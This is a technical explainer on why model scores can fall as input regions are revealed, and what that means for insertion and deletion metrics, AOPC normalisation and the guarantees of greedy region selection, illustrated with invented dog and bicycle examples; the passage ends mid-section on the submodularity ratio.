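# Non-monotone model outputs in insertion, deletion and greedy attribution

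## What does it mean for a model's output to rise as evidence is revealed?

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of its input, such as which patches of a photograph led an image classifier to output "dog", or which words of a review led a language model to classify it as negative. Many of these methods hide part of the input, run the model again and use the change in the model's score to measure the importance of the hidden part. Repeating this step by step gives a curve of the score against the amount of evidence revealed. People who design or evaluate attribution methods often assume that adding relevant evidence never lowers the score, a property called monotonicity. Some also assume diminishing returns, or submodularity, meaning that each further piece of evidence adds less than it would have added earlier. The way a neural network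 computes its score does not guarantee either property.

### Regions, masks and the response

A region is one unit of the input that the experimenter reveals or hides as a whole. In an image it can be a pixel, a square patch or a superpixel, which is a clump of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. In text it can be a word or an entire document. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), for example, divides images either into superpixels or into the segments found by Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model. Coarse regions keep the computation manageable because n regions give 2ⁿ possible sets to reveal, so three regions give eight sets and fifty give more than a quadrillion.

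A classifier needs a complete image, so the hidden regions must be filled with a substitute, called the mask or, in many papers, the baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) sort the masks they tested on images into four groups: added noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, local substitutes such as shuffled pixels, and spectral masks that keep part of the image's frequency content. For text, methods usually replace the hidden word with a special mask token or leave it out.

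For a fixed input, mask and target, such as the class "dog", the response G(S) is the model's score for that target when only the regions in the set S are visible. The score may be a probability or a logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. Because only S varies, G is a set function, meaning that it assigns one number to each set of regions. Changing the target or the mask changes G, even for the same photograph and model.

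This example uses invented numbers for a photograph of a dog behind a fence, divided into three regions. The model returns a score even for a fully masked image, and with all three regions hidden it gives "dog" 0.20. Revealing the head adds 0.50, revealing the paw adds 0.10, and revealing the fence subtracts 0.20, regardless of which other regions are visible.

| Regions revealed (S) | How the score builds up | G(S) |
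|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| head | 0.20 + 0.50 | 0.70 |
| paw | 0.20 + 0.10 | 0.30 |
| fence | 0.20 − 0.20 | 0.00 |
| head, paw | 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.10 | 0.80 |
| head, fence | 0.20 + 0.50 − 0.20 | 0.50 |
| paw, fence | 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.20 | 0.10 |
| head, paw, fence | 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.20 | 0.60 |

The head and paw alone score 0.80, but the full photograph scores 0.60. The fence is a suppressive region, meaning its presence lowers the response for the target.

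### Insertion and deletion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the pair of curves that most of this literature uses. RISE is itself an attribution method. It covers an image with several thousand random masks, records the model's score for each masked copy, and takes a pixel's importance to be the average score over the masks that leave it visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko wanted to compare RISE with other methods using a measure that did not depend on human opinion. A common test at the time checked whether an explanation pointed at the box that a person had drawn around the object. But a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and the box test would then penalise an explanation for correctly reporting the road.

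The deletion curve tracks the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from the full image, from most to least important according to the attribution method. A good ranking makes the probability drop sharply early on, which gives a small area under the curve. The insertion curve starts from a masked image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. With the ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs, RISE had an insertion area of 0.727 and a deletion area of 0.108. Grad-CAM, which computes importance from the network's internal activations and gradients, had areas of 0.677 and 0.123.

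An earlier procedure, pixel flipping, also removed pixels in order. The Quantus evaluation toolkit's page on PyPI, the Python package index, credits it to Bach and colleagues in 2015, and *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) notes that some authors call it the deletion metric. According to Picard and colleagues, insertion and deletion are now the most popular measures of whether an attribution is faithful to the model.

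The area has a simple formula. Let U be the set of all n regions, and let Pₜ be the set of the t regions that an explanation ranks highest. Then

insertion area = [G(P₁) + G(P₂) + … + G(Pₙ)] / n

deletion area = [G(U without P₁) + G(U without P₂) + … + G(U without Pₙ)] / n

Each area is the mean response over the n steps, which is how Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) write the insertion area in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead weight each step by the size of the region it reveals, so a large patch of sky counts for more than a small paw. Petsiuk and colleagues also include the starting point, before any pixel has changed. If straight lines join the points, the insertion area that includes the start is smaller than the mean by [G(U) − G(none)] / 2n. This difference is the same for every order of the same regions, so it doesn't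 change which order scores highest.

For the dog, the order head, paw, fence gives insertion values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.70. Its deletion values are 0.10, 0.00 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.10. No other order does better on either measure. Yet the insertion curve falls and the deletion curve rises at the last step. Neither mean shows this, which is one reason such areas can mislead.

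RISE used a different mask for each curve. For insertion, it started from a blurred image, because sharp-edged pieces on a uniform canvas can add evidence of their own. An oval piece, for example, may look like a balloon. For deletion, it set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The two curves therefore trace different responses. Under a single mask, deleting the top t of n regions would leave the bottom n − t visible, so the deletion curve would be the insertion curve of the reversed order read backwards, and measuring one would give the other. It is hard to tell whether a dip in either curve comes from the model or from the mask.

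### Never falling is not the same as diminishing returns

Both assumptions concern the marginal gain of a region i, the change in the response when i joins the regions already in view:

gain of i given S = G(S with i) − G(S)

A response is monotone if revealing more regions never lowers it:

G(S) ≤ G(T) whenever T contains S

*Submodularity in Action* (2020) uses this definition, which is equivalent to requiring that no marginal gain is negative, since S can be expanded to T by adding one region at a time. The condition is demanding because a single negative gain breaks monotonicity. Three regions have twelve marginal gains, since each region can be added to any of the four subsets of the other two. In the dog example, four of the twelve are negative, all from adding the fence.

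The condition is even harder to meet for every class at once when the outputs are probabilities. Class probabilities add up to one, so if revealing a region raises the probability of "dog", it must lower the probability of some other class. The responses for all classes can be monotone together only if revealing regions never changes any of the probabilities.

A response is submodular if a region's marginal gain never grows as more regions come into view. In symbols, whenever T contains S and i lies outside T,

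G(S with i) − G(S) ≥ G(T with i) − G(T)

It is supermodular if a region's marginal gain never shrinks as more regions come into view, which reverses the sign:

G(S with i) − G(S) ≤ G(T with i) − G(T)

*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) states both definitions for candidate image regions, with the gloss that supermodular functions show cooperative effects. A response that satisfies both is modular, or additive: each region adds the same amount in every context. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) gives the equivalent form, in which a modular function is a sum of fixed values, one per element. With a non-zero score for the empty image, that becomes

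G(S) = G(none) + the sum of wᵢ over the regions i in S

where wᵢ is the fixed contribution of region i. The dog response has this form, with weights 0.50, 0.10 and −0.20.

The pairwise interaction measures how far two regions depart from simple addition:

interaction of i and j given S = G(S with i and j) − G(S with i) − G(S with j) + G(S)

The interaction between i and j is the gain of i with j already in view, minus the gain of i without j. A negative interaction means redundancy and a positive one means synergy. For head and paw it is 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0, and it stays at zero with the fence in view. Adding one region to the context changes the gain of i by the interaction between i and that region. A response is therefore submodular when no interaction in any context is positive, supermodular when none is negative, and modular when all are zero.

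A marginal gain is like the slope of a curve, and *Submodularity in Action* calls it the discrete derivative. An interaction is like the change in slope. Monotonicity restricts only the sign of the slope and submodularity restricts only how the slope changes, so neither has to imply the other. The dog response is modular, and therefore submodular, but it is not monotone, which shows that submodularity does not imply monotonicity.

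*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) gives an example of a function that is strictly monotone but neither submodular nor supermodular. The function is the price a typical person would pay for any combination of coffee, tea, milk and lemon. Adding an item always raises the price. Coffee and tea together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, because either will wake the drinker up, which rules out supermodularity. The function isn't submodular either, since coffee and milk are worth more together than apart. The example also shows why the definitions have to cover every context, not just pairs in isolation. Lemon and milk do not interact on their own, but they become substitutes once there is tea in the cup, because nobody wants both in it.

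Chen and colleagues allow for all of these patterns in image attribution. They expect redundant regions, complementary regions and distractors with negative gains. They treat monotonicity as "a separate property" from submodularity and require neither of the objective that their method maximises. This matters in practice because the classical guarantee for greedy region selection, which adds the region with the largest marginal gain at each step, assumes both properties.

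### Four properties that share a name

In this literature, "monotonicity" has at least four meanings. The meaning just defined, monotonicity of G over sets, is the one that matters when someone reveals regions and expects the score to rise.

Another meaning concerns best subsets, where the best subset of size k is the set of k regions with the highest response. If the best set of k regions always lies inside the best set of k + 1, the best subsets are nested, and Møller and colleagues call this monotonicity. They point out that anyone who presents a single map of graded importance implicitly assumes it, since otherwise each k would need its own map. They also concede that it is "arguably unrealistic" for many real models. Neither nesting nor monotonicity over sets implies the other. In the dog example the best sets are the head, then head and paw, then everything, so they are nested although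 G is not monotone. For the opposite case, suppose an empty image scores 0.20, region a alone scores 0.50, and b and c score 0.40 each. Let b and c together score 0.90, any pair that includes a score 0.60, and the full image score 0.90. Adding a region never lowers this response, but the best sets are not nested, because the best single region is a and the best pair is b and c.

Explanation toolkits use "monotonicity" to mean agreement between a ranking and the observed changes in score. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), the paper that presents the AI Explainability 360 toolkit, describes a "Monotonicity" metric that starts from base values, restores the features with positive relevance in increasing order of importance, and checks that the class probability keeps rising. An accurate explanation of the dog response passes this check, because restoring the paw and then the head raises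 the score from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.80. The fence is never restored because its relevance is negative. If a response were monotone over sets, every ranking would pass, even a backwards one, because the score would rise in any order.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a metric by Nguyen and Martínez that Quantus also lists under "monotonicity". It is the rank correlation between the absolute size of each attribution and the expected change in the output when that one feature varies. If varying a feature means hiding it from the full photograph, the dog's head, fence and paw change the score by 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10 in absolute terms. An accurate explanation has the same three magnitudes and earns a perfect correlation of 1, even though one of the changes goes in the opposite direction from the other two. Subhash and colleagues also define the toolkit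 check as a correlation between each feature's importance and the score with only that feature in view, whereas the toolkit paper describes a cumulative procedure. A high "monotonicity" score from any of these metrics describes the explanation and does not establish that the model's response is monotone.

The remaining sense of "monotone" applies to numerical inputs. A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature's value, with all others held fixed, never lowers the prediction. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that this is the most common meaning of the term in its field. The standard examples come from lending. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023), for instance, the predicted probability of default should rise with the number of past dues. This differs from attribution, where a hidden region is revealed, because the feature is always present and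 only its value changes.

The two meet in one special case. A network whose weights are all non-negative, with activation functions that never decrease, is monotone in every input value. If the mask is black, revealing a pixel can only raise its value, so the response for any output of such a network is also monotone over sets. With a blurred or grey mask the argument fails, because revealing a dark pixel lowers its value. Ordinary image classifiers have negative weights anyway, and as Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, observe, monotone networks cannot approximate every function well. Their own method splits a trained network built from rectified linear units, which output max(x, 0), into two monotone networks and subtracts one from the other. The split rests on the identity

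max(a − b, 0) = max(a, b) − b

Neither term on the right ever falls as b grows, but their difference can.

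## What do insertion and deletion scores take for granted?

The area under an insertion or deletion curve reduces the whole curve to one average. If the response only rises as regions are revealed, two rankings can differ only in how early their curves rise, and the average captures that well. If the response can also fall, curves with quite different shapes can have the same average. Many readers also take the ten highest-ranked regions to be the best set of ten, which requires the separate assumption that the best subsets are nested.

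### Peaks, upturns and the area

For the dog photograph, the ranking head, paw, fence gives these two curves:

| Step | Insertion: regions in view | G | Deletion: regions in view | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.20 | head, paw, fence | 0.60 |
| 1 | head | 0.70 | paw, fence | 0.10 |
| 2 | head, paw | 0.80 | fence | 0.00 |
| 3 | head, paw, fence | 0.60 | none | 0.20 |

The insertion curve peaks just before the fence appears, and the deletion curve rises when the fence is removed. The insertion mean of 0.70 is higher than the full photograph's score, which is impossible if the response is monotone, since no partial image could then outscore the full one. Likewise, the deletion mean of 0.10 is lower than the fully masked image's score of 0.20. Either comparison can quickly reveal a non-monotone response from a reported area, provided both endpoint scores are known and all the scores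 come from the same mask.

Passing the check doesn't establish monotonicity, though. Inserting the head, fence and paw in that order gives values of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.60. The mean would be the same if the model's output reached 0.60 with the head and stayed there.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derived a formula for what goes into the area. They split the response into an effect Δ for each region alone and a further effect for each group of regions, which is whatever the group adds beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups. For a pair, this is the pairwise interaction with everything else masked. Written for the mean over n steps, their result is

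insertion area = G(none) + (1/n) × the sum over groups u of (n − last(u) + 1) × Δᵤ

where last(u) is the position in the ranking of the group's last member. Each effect counts once for every step from the moment its group is complete. The dog response has no group effects, so the area is 0.20 + (3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.20)/3 = 0.70. The fence does the least damage in last place, where its −0.20 counts only once. With interactions, a high-scoring ranking also completes synergistic groups early and holds back at least one member of each redundant group.

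Most attribution methods do not choose their rankings this way. The Shapley value of a region, for example, is its marginal gain averaged over all possible orders. Hama and colleagues show with a small construction that ranking by Shapley value can miss the largest area. Suppose three regions add 3, 2 and 1 on their own, starting from zero, and the first two overlap, so together they add 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the regions are inserted in the order 1, 2, 3, giving values of 3, 3.5 and 4.5. The order 1, 3, 2 gives a larger area, with values of 3, 4 and 4.5. This response never falls and has diminishing returns throughout, so the Shapley ranking can miss the largest area even when both common assumptions hold. Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley ranking does maximise the area when the response is an increasing function of an additive model, as in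 logistic regression.

### When the best ranking contains the best subsets

Møller and colleagues show what nestedness would add. Let Tₖ be the best set of k regions and Pₖ the top k regions of some ranking.

1. Pₖ is one of the sets of size k, so G(Pₖ) ≤ G(Tₖ).
2. Averaging over k, no ranking can have an insertion area above the mean of G(T₁), …, G(Tₙ). This ceiling applies to every response.
3. If each best set lies inside the next, listing the region that each one adds gives a ranking with Pₖ = Tₖ for every k. That ranking reaches the ceiling.
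4. A ranking with the largest area must therefore reach the ceiling too, which it can do only by matching the best score at every k. Its top k regions are a best set for every budget k.

Nothing in the argument requires G to be monotone over sets, so it covers the dog example too.

When the best sets of regions are not nested, the ceiling can be unreachable even for a monotone response. In the earlier example with regions a, b and c, the best single region is a but the best pair is b and c, so the ceiling is the mean of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90, or 0.77. No ranking reaches it. The best insertion ranking is b, c, a, which puts the best single region last and has values of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.90, averaging 0.73. The best deletion ranking is b, a, c, so the two tests' best rankings place a differently even under a single mask. For a linear model, by contrast, Picard and colleagues prove that a method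 optimal for deletion is also optimal for insertion.

Møller and colleagues accept that nestedness is unrealistic for many models but reply that their own method, Ra-NEM, does not need it. Ra-NEM trains a small network to predict an importance map from the internal activations of a frozen classifier. For each training image, it draws random budgets k, perturbs the map with random noise, reveals the top k pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. It then adjusts the small network to raise the probability of the class the classifier predicts for the full image. The insertion area is the mean response over all budgets, so training on random budgets amounts to maximising an estimate of that area.

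On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG16, where RISE led by 0.139. The reply is partly fair, because the training works whether or not the best subsets are nested. But if they aren't nested, the ranking Ra-NEM is trained to produce is a compromise across budgets, and its top five regions may not be the best set of five.

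The claim by Møller and colleagues that any single importance map assumes nestedness is harder to accept. The top-k sets of any map are nested, because the top three regions always include the top two. But the model's best sets may not be nested, and a map depends on their being nested only if it is meant to list them.

Many maps have a purpose other than choosing the best k regions for every k. Shapley values, for example, average each region's marginal gains. In the example with a, b and c, they are correctly about 0.27 each for b and c and 0.17 for a, even though a is the best single region. Similarly, LIME and SHAP fit an additive approximation to the response. The approximation has nested best subsets, but the response may not. The argument of Møller and colleagues therefore holds for a map meant to show which k regions to keep at every k, but not for importance maps in general.

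### How close can a ranking come to the best score?

Several earlier methods had optimised the curves directly, though Møller and colleagues knew of none. In April 2026, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues had trained a network on the areas under both curves in *Learn to Rank*, replacing the hard sorting of pixels with a smooth approximation. They also cite methods that optimise the ranking separately for each image.

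In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) asked why people who accept such a score as the measure of quality don't search for the ranking that optimises it. They used two scores common in language research. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the response as the top-ranked words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average shortfall from the full-text response as the top-ranked words are added, so lower is better. Apart from a constant and a change of sign, these are the areas under the deletion and insertion curves.

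Their test sentences averaged 19 words, and 19 words have more than 10¹⁷ possible orders. Zhou and Shah therefore used beam search, which builds rankings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings, in their case 100, at each step. This works because both scores are sums over steps, so a partial ranking already has a partial score. On a sentiment classifier based on the RoBERTa language model, the results were:

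| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Greedy search, which keeps only one partial ranking, already gave a difference of 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per input, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. On these sentences, early choices seem to have rarely ruled out much better rankings, although neither search is guaranteed to find the best one.

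Zhou and Shah found little sign, on related measures, that beam search exploits quirks of the score. When words were removed in the beam-search order, the predicted class changed after 25.2% of them on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. They also retrained the classifier on data with planted words or sentences that determined the label. Beam search found every planted word, as LIME did, but had mixed results on planted sentences.

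Beam search doesn't show how far its ranking falls short of the best one. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, measured that gap with a method called TRACE. They prove that finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm finds it efficiently in every case. TRACE uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps pairs of patches in a ranking. It keeps every swap that improves the score and occasionally accepts one that worsens it, to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

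To see how close this comes to the optimum, Wang and Wang divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches. That gives 65,536 possible sets of patches, few enough to check them all and find the best set of each size. The scores of these best sets form an upper bound like the one derived above, which they note a ranking can reach only if the best sets are nested. With a ResNet-18 classifier, the annealed rankings came so close to this bound that the gap was almost invisible in the plots, and greedy search did slightly worse.

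This is fairly direct evidence about nestedness, since using one ranking for every budget barely worsened the scores. The best sets themselves may still not have been nested, because sets with few patches in common can have nearly equal scores. The division was also coarse, with each patch covering a sixteenth of the photograph.

Monotonicity held much less well in the same study. With 49 patches, the probability of the predicted class rose substantially as Wang and Wang deleted the patches that TRACE ranked least important. In real classifiers, as in the dog example, one ranking may therefore work for nearly every budget even though the response falls as some patches appear.

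TRACE also scored far above eight established attribution methods in the 49-patch test. Wang and Wang summed the response over the deletion steps when deleting the least important patches first, then subtracted the sum when deleting the most important first. On ResNet-18, TRACE scored between 31.7 and 33.8, depending on the mask, while Grad-CAM, the best of the eight, scored between 16.2 and 17.4. Part of that gap arises because TRACE optimises the same quantity that the test measures. When Wang and Wang optimised the ranking for the logit instead of the probability, the probability-based score on one mask fell from 31.7 to 25.0.

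A high score also doesn't show how the network produced its output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly, then examines the network's hidden computation, because a large area under the curve shows only that the revealed pixels suffice along one particular path.

### Scores that expect the curve to rise

Some measures go further and score an explanation by how consistently the curve rises. One measure that Zhou and Shah tested inserts words from least to most important and computes the rank correlation between the step number and the response. A perfect score of 1 means that the response rose at every step. Random rankings scored highest, averaging 0.599, compared with 0.423 for beam search and 0.342 for LIME.

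Zhou and Shah trace this to words that count against the prediction, such as "boring" in a positive review. An accurate signed ranking puts these words at the bottom, so they are inserted first and lower the response before the supporting words raise it again. A more accurate ranking makes this U shape deeper and the correlation worse. A random ranking mixes the two kinds of words, so its curve rises fairly steadily on average.

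The dog example shows the same effect. Inserting fence, paw and head, in that order, takes the response from 0.20 to 0.00, 0.10 and 0.60, giving a rank correlation of 0.4. Swapping the paw and the head, which wrongly makes the paw the most important region, gives 0.00, 0.50 and 0.60 and raises the correlation to 0.8. The average correlation over all six rankings is 0.53, so a random ranking scores higher on average than the correct one.

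The AI Explainability 360 toolkit leaves out every feature with a negative attribution. Zhou and Shah point out that an explainer could exploit this by subtracting a constant from all its attributions until only the top feature remained positive. It would then score perfectly as long as that feature raised the response.

Other measures remove the falls from the curve before computing the area. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, describe the insertion response as "a monotonically increasing curve" and normalise it so that it never falls. Their score penalises the gap between the response and the cumulative share of attribution magnitude, which can never fall. They report that performance information curves, an earlier family of measures, are also prevented from decreasing.

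Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, spell out the steps for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They rescale the response so that the fully masked input scores 0 and the full input scores 1:

rescaled response at step k = [G(Pₖ) − G(none)] / [G(U) − G(none)]

They then replace each insertion value with the highest value so far, and each deletion value with the lowest so far. Finally, they clip all the values to the range from 0 to 1.

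On the dog photograph, this processing hides the fence's harmful effect. The ranking head, paw, fence has rescaled values of 1.25, 1.50 and 1.00, and the ranking head, fence, paw has 1.25, 0.75 and 1.00. After the running maximum and clipping, both become 1, 1 and 1. The second ranking therefore gets a perfect insertion score even though it puts a harmful region above a helpful one, and its deletion score is perfect too. The processed area measures how soon the response first reaches each level, not whether it stays there. Yuan and colleagues report that their attribution method improves insertion area by 7.1% and deletion area by 18.0% when it ranks image and text tokens together, but these are improvements only in how soon the response first reaches each level.

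Counting how often the decision changes has a similar effect. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measures how often the predicted class flips as tokens are added or removed in steps of 5%. If the dog classifier's threshold were 0.50, revealing the head would settle the decision, and the later peak and drop would not affect the count.

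### Putting different models on one scale

Interactions can distort a comparison between models even when no region lowers the response. Such comparisons commonly use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines as the average difference between the original response and the response after each removal. If a removal raises the response above its original value, that step contributes a negative term, which can cancel a drop at another step.

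*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the attainable range depends on the model. One of its toy models outputs 0.7 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, plus 0.3 if feature 3 or feature 4 is present. Another has the same weights but requires both features of each pair. Neither output ever falls when a feature is added. In the "or" model, removing the first feature of a pair changes nothing, so the average drop lies between 0.325 and 0.60, depending on the order of removal. In the "and" model, removing the first feature of a pair removes the pair's whole contribution, and the range is 0.65 to 0.925. The worst ranking for the "and" model therefore scores higher than the best ranking for the "or" model, so redundancy alone can make an explanation look unfaithful.

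Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found a typical upper limit of about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. They also found eleven papers at leading venues that compare raw AOPC scores across models. Their repair rescales each score between the lowest and highest values attainable for that model and input:

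normalised score = (AOPC − lowest attainable) / (highest attainable − lowest attainable)

For long texts, they estimate the limits with a beam search similar to Zhou and Shah's. The repair often changed which models looked most faithfully explained. On the AG-News dataset, the old and new rankings of models by comprehensiveness had a rank correlation of only 0.25. The ranking of attribution methods for a given model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across the datasets.

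The normalisation depends on the search finding the best and worst rankings, which set the scale. A beam size of five was enough for most datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG-News affect the output only when several are removed together, but they did not test this. The normalisation also does not remove peaks and upturns, because the best and worst rankings can have them too.

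Hama and colleagues expect the curves of regression models to be much less monotone than those of image classifiers. For regression, they propose a different reference, a straight line between the curve's endpoints, and measure the area between the line and the curve. If the response is additive, a random ranking scores zero on average. For insertion, redundancy between pairs of features raises that average above zero and synergy lowers it below zero, so zero represents chance performance only when the interactions are absent or cancel out.

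Several recent measures show the peak. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with images so large that the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the area. It plots deletion on a logarithmic scale so that the first step doesn't remove all the evidence. Its normalised score can exceed 1 when masking raises the response above that of the full image.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) counts a peak in an explanation's favour. In one of its examples, masking tokens that the explanation ranks low raises the similarity between an image and its caption above the original value. A gradient-based ranking fails to find those tokens. The paper calls them redundant, but if removing them raises the score, they are suppressive in the sense used here.

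*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) reports the highest point of the insertion curve separately from the area under it, and emphasises the highest point in tasks that aim to correct a wrong prediction by hiding part of the image. For the dog photograph, the highest point would be 0.80, when the head and paw are visible and the fence is still hidden.

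## What does greedy region selection guarantee, and under which conditions?

Greedy region selection adds the region with the largest marginal gain at each step. In experiments by Zhou and Shah and by Wang and Wang, it performed nearly as well as slower searches. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if the response G is non-negative, monotone and submodular, the first k greedy picks score at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest score that any k regions can reach. Chen and colleagues cite this theorem to justify their own greedy attribution search, but it applies only if their objective meets these conditions.

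### Each pick closes part of the gap

Buchbinder and Feldman (2017), in *Submodular Functions Maximization Problems*, give a short proof that uses each condition in one identifiable line. Let A be the set of regions greedy search has revealed so far and T the best set of k regions. The gap is G(T) − G(A).

1. Revealing A and T together gives a score of at least G(T), because adding regions to T cannot lower its score. The regions of T would therefore close the whole gap if they all joined A. This line uses monotonicity.
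2. Suppose they join one at a time. Each gain is then no larger than it would be if that region joined A by itself, so the separate gains over A add up to at least the gap. This line uses submodularity.
3. T has at most k regions, so at least one of them has a gain over A of at least 1/k of the gap.
4. Greedy search picks the region with the largest gain, so its next pick also closes at least 1/k of the gap.

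Writing Pₖ for the first k greedy picks, this gives

G(T) − G(Pₖ) ≤ (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × [G(T) − G(none)]

The factor (1 − 1/k)ᵏ is 0.25 for two regions, 0.33 for five and 0.35 for ten, and it rises toward 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows. Since the factor stays below 1/e and G(none) is not negative, greedy search reaches at least 63% of G(T).

When the masked image already has a high score, the inequality is more useful than the claim that greedy selection reaches 63% of the best score. Suppose the masked image scores 0.60 and the best k regions score 0.90. Then 63% of the best score is 0.57, which is less than the masked image scores. The inequality guarantees 63% of the possible improvement of 0.30, so greedy selection scores at least 0.789.

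Greedy search can miss the best set even when both conditions hold. In an invented example using a photograph of a bicycle, the empty set scores 0, the frame alone scores 0.42, and each wheel alone scores 0.40. The frame with one wheel scores 0.61, and both wheels score 0.80, with or without the frame. With a budget of two regions, greedy search picks the frame first and ends at 0.61, which is 76% of the best score and just above the guaranteed 75%.

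Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, proved that no algorithm with a comparable amount of computation can guarantee more than greedy selection does. They also describe a family of algorithms that use more computation, trying every possible starting set of a given size and completing each one greedily. For a budget of five, starting from each region in turn raises the guarantee from 67% to 75%, but multiplies the computation by roughly the number of regions.

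Buchbinder and Feldman describe a variant that saves computation by examining only a random sample of regions at each step, but its guarantee is weaker. To pick 10 regions out of 50, it needs about 120 evaluations instead of 455, and its expected score is at least 53% of the best.

### From one budget to the whole insertion curve

Greedy search does not use the budget k when it chooses a region, so its first five picks are the same whether the budget is five or fifty. One greedy ranking therefore satisfies the bound at every step t:

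G(Pₜ) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × G(Tₜ)

where Tₜ is the best set of t regions. Averaging over t shows that the insertion area of the greedy ranking is at least 63% of the mean of the best scores. No ranking can exceed that mean, so the greedy area is also at least 63% of the best attainable area. The best subsets do not have to be nested. In the bicycle example they are not, since the best single region is the frame and the best pair is the two wheels. The greedy ranking there has an area of 0.61, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking.

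The 63% bound is loose towards the end of the curve. At the last step every ranking reveals the whole image, so the greedy score equals the best score. *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) proves tighter bounds for sets that contain at least half of the regions.

Gu and colleagues use the same step-by-step argument for PhaseWin, which uses fewer evaluations by accepting regions whose gain is close enough to the largest. They prove the area bound only for regions of equal size. If larger regions count for more, two rankings can give different weights to the same step, and the averaging argument no longer works. Their bound also depends on several assumed constants, including one for how closely the search objective tracks the response.

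The theorem doesn't apply to the deletion area. Under a single mask, hiding the set S lowers the score by G(U) − G(U without S), where U is the full set of regions. If G is submodular, this drop is supermodular. For example, hiding one of two redundant regions changes the score little, but then hiding the other changes it a lot. A greedy deletion ranking uses only the small first change, so the proof fails at line 2 unless the response is additive.

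### What happens when one condition fails

Buchbinder and Feldman show with a simple example that submodularity alone is not enough. One region, u, is special:

G(S) = the number of regions in S, if u is hidden

G(S) = 2, if u is visible

Suppose the score equals the number of visible regions while region u is hidden, and equals 2 once u is visible. Returns diminish because every other region adds 1 while u is hidden and 0 afterwards, and u adds 2 minus the number of regions already visible. Greedy search picks u first, because u adds 2 and every other region adds 1. The score then stays at 2, while any k of the other regions would score k. Dividing by the total number of regions would put the score between 0 and 1 without changing the argument.

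For a budget of ten, greedy search therefore reaches 20% of the best score, and the percentage falls as the budget grows. Stopping early doesn't help, because the search picks u first. With u and ten other regions, the greedy ranking also has a smaller insertion area, 2 compared with about 5.2 when u is placed last. The proof fails at line 1 because adding u to the best set lowers its score from k to 2.

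Monotonicity alone is not enough either. Suppose the response is 1 when all k regions of some hidden set H are visible, and 0 otherwise. This response never falls as regions are added, but every gain is zero until k − 1 members of H are visible, so until then greedy search picks arbitrarily. With 50 regions and a hidden set of five, five random picks find H about once in 2.1 million attempts. The proof fails at line 2 because the separate gains add up to 0 but the joint gain is 1.

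A search in the other direction, starting from the full image, would find H with one evaluation per region. It would hide the regions one at a time and restore any whose removal dropped the score to zero, until only H remained. If the score were also zero on every set larger than H, this search would fail too, and no search could do better than guessing.

### Guarantees for responses that are nearly submodular

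Between full submodularity and a completely hidden set, the guarantee weakens gradually. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure the distance with the submodularity ratio γ. For regions A already in view and a set B of up to k further regions, they compare

(the sum of the separate gains of the regions in B) / (the gain of B as a whole)

and take γ to be the smallest value over all such A and B. If two regions add 0.10 each on their own and 0.80 together, then γ is at most 0.25. For the hidden set it is 0.

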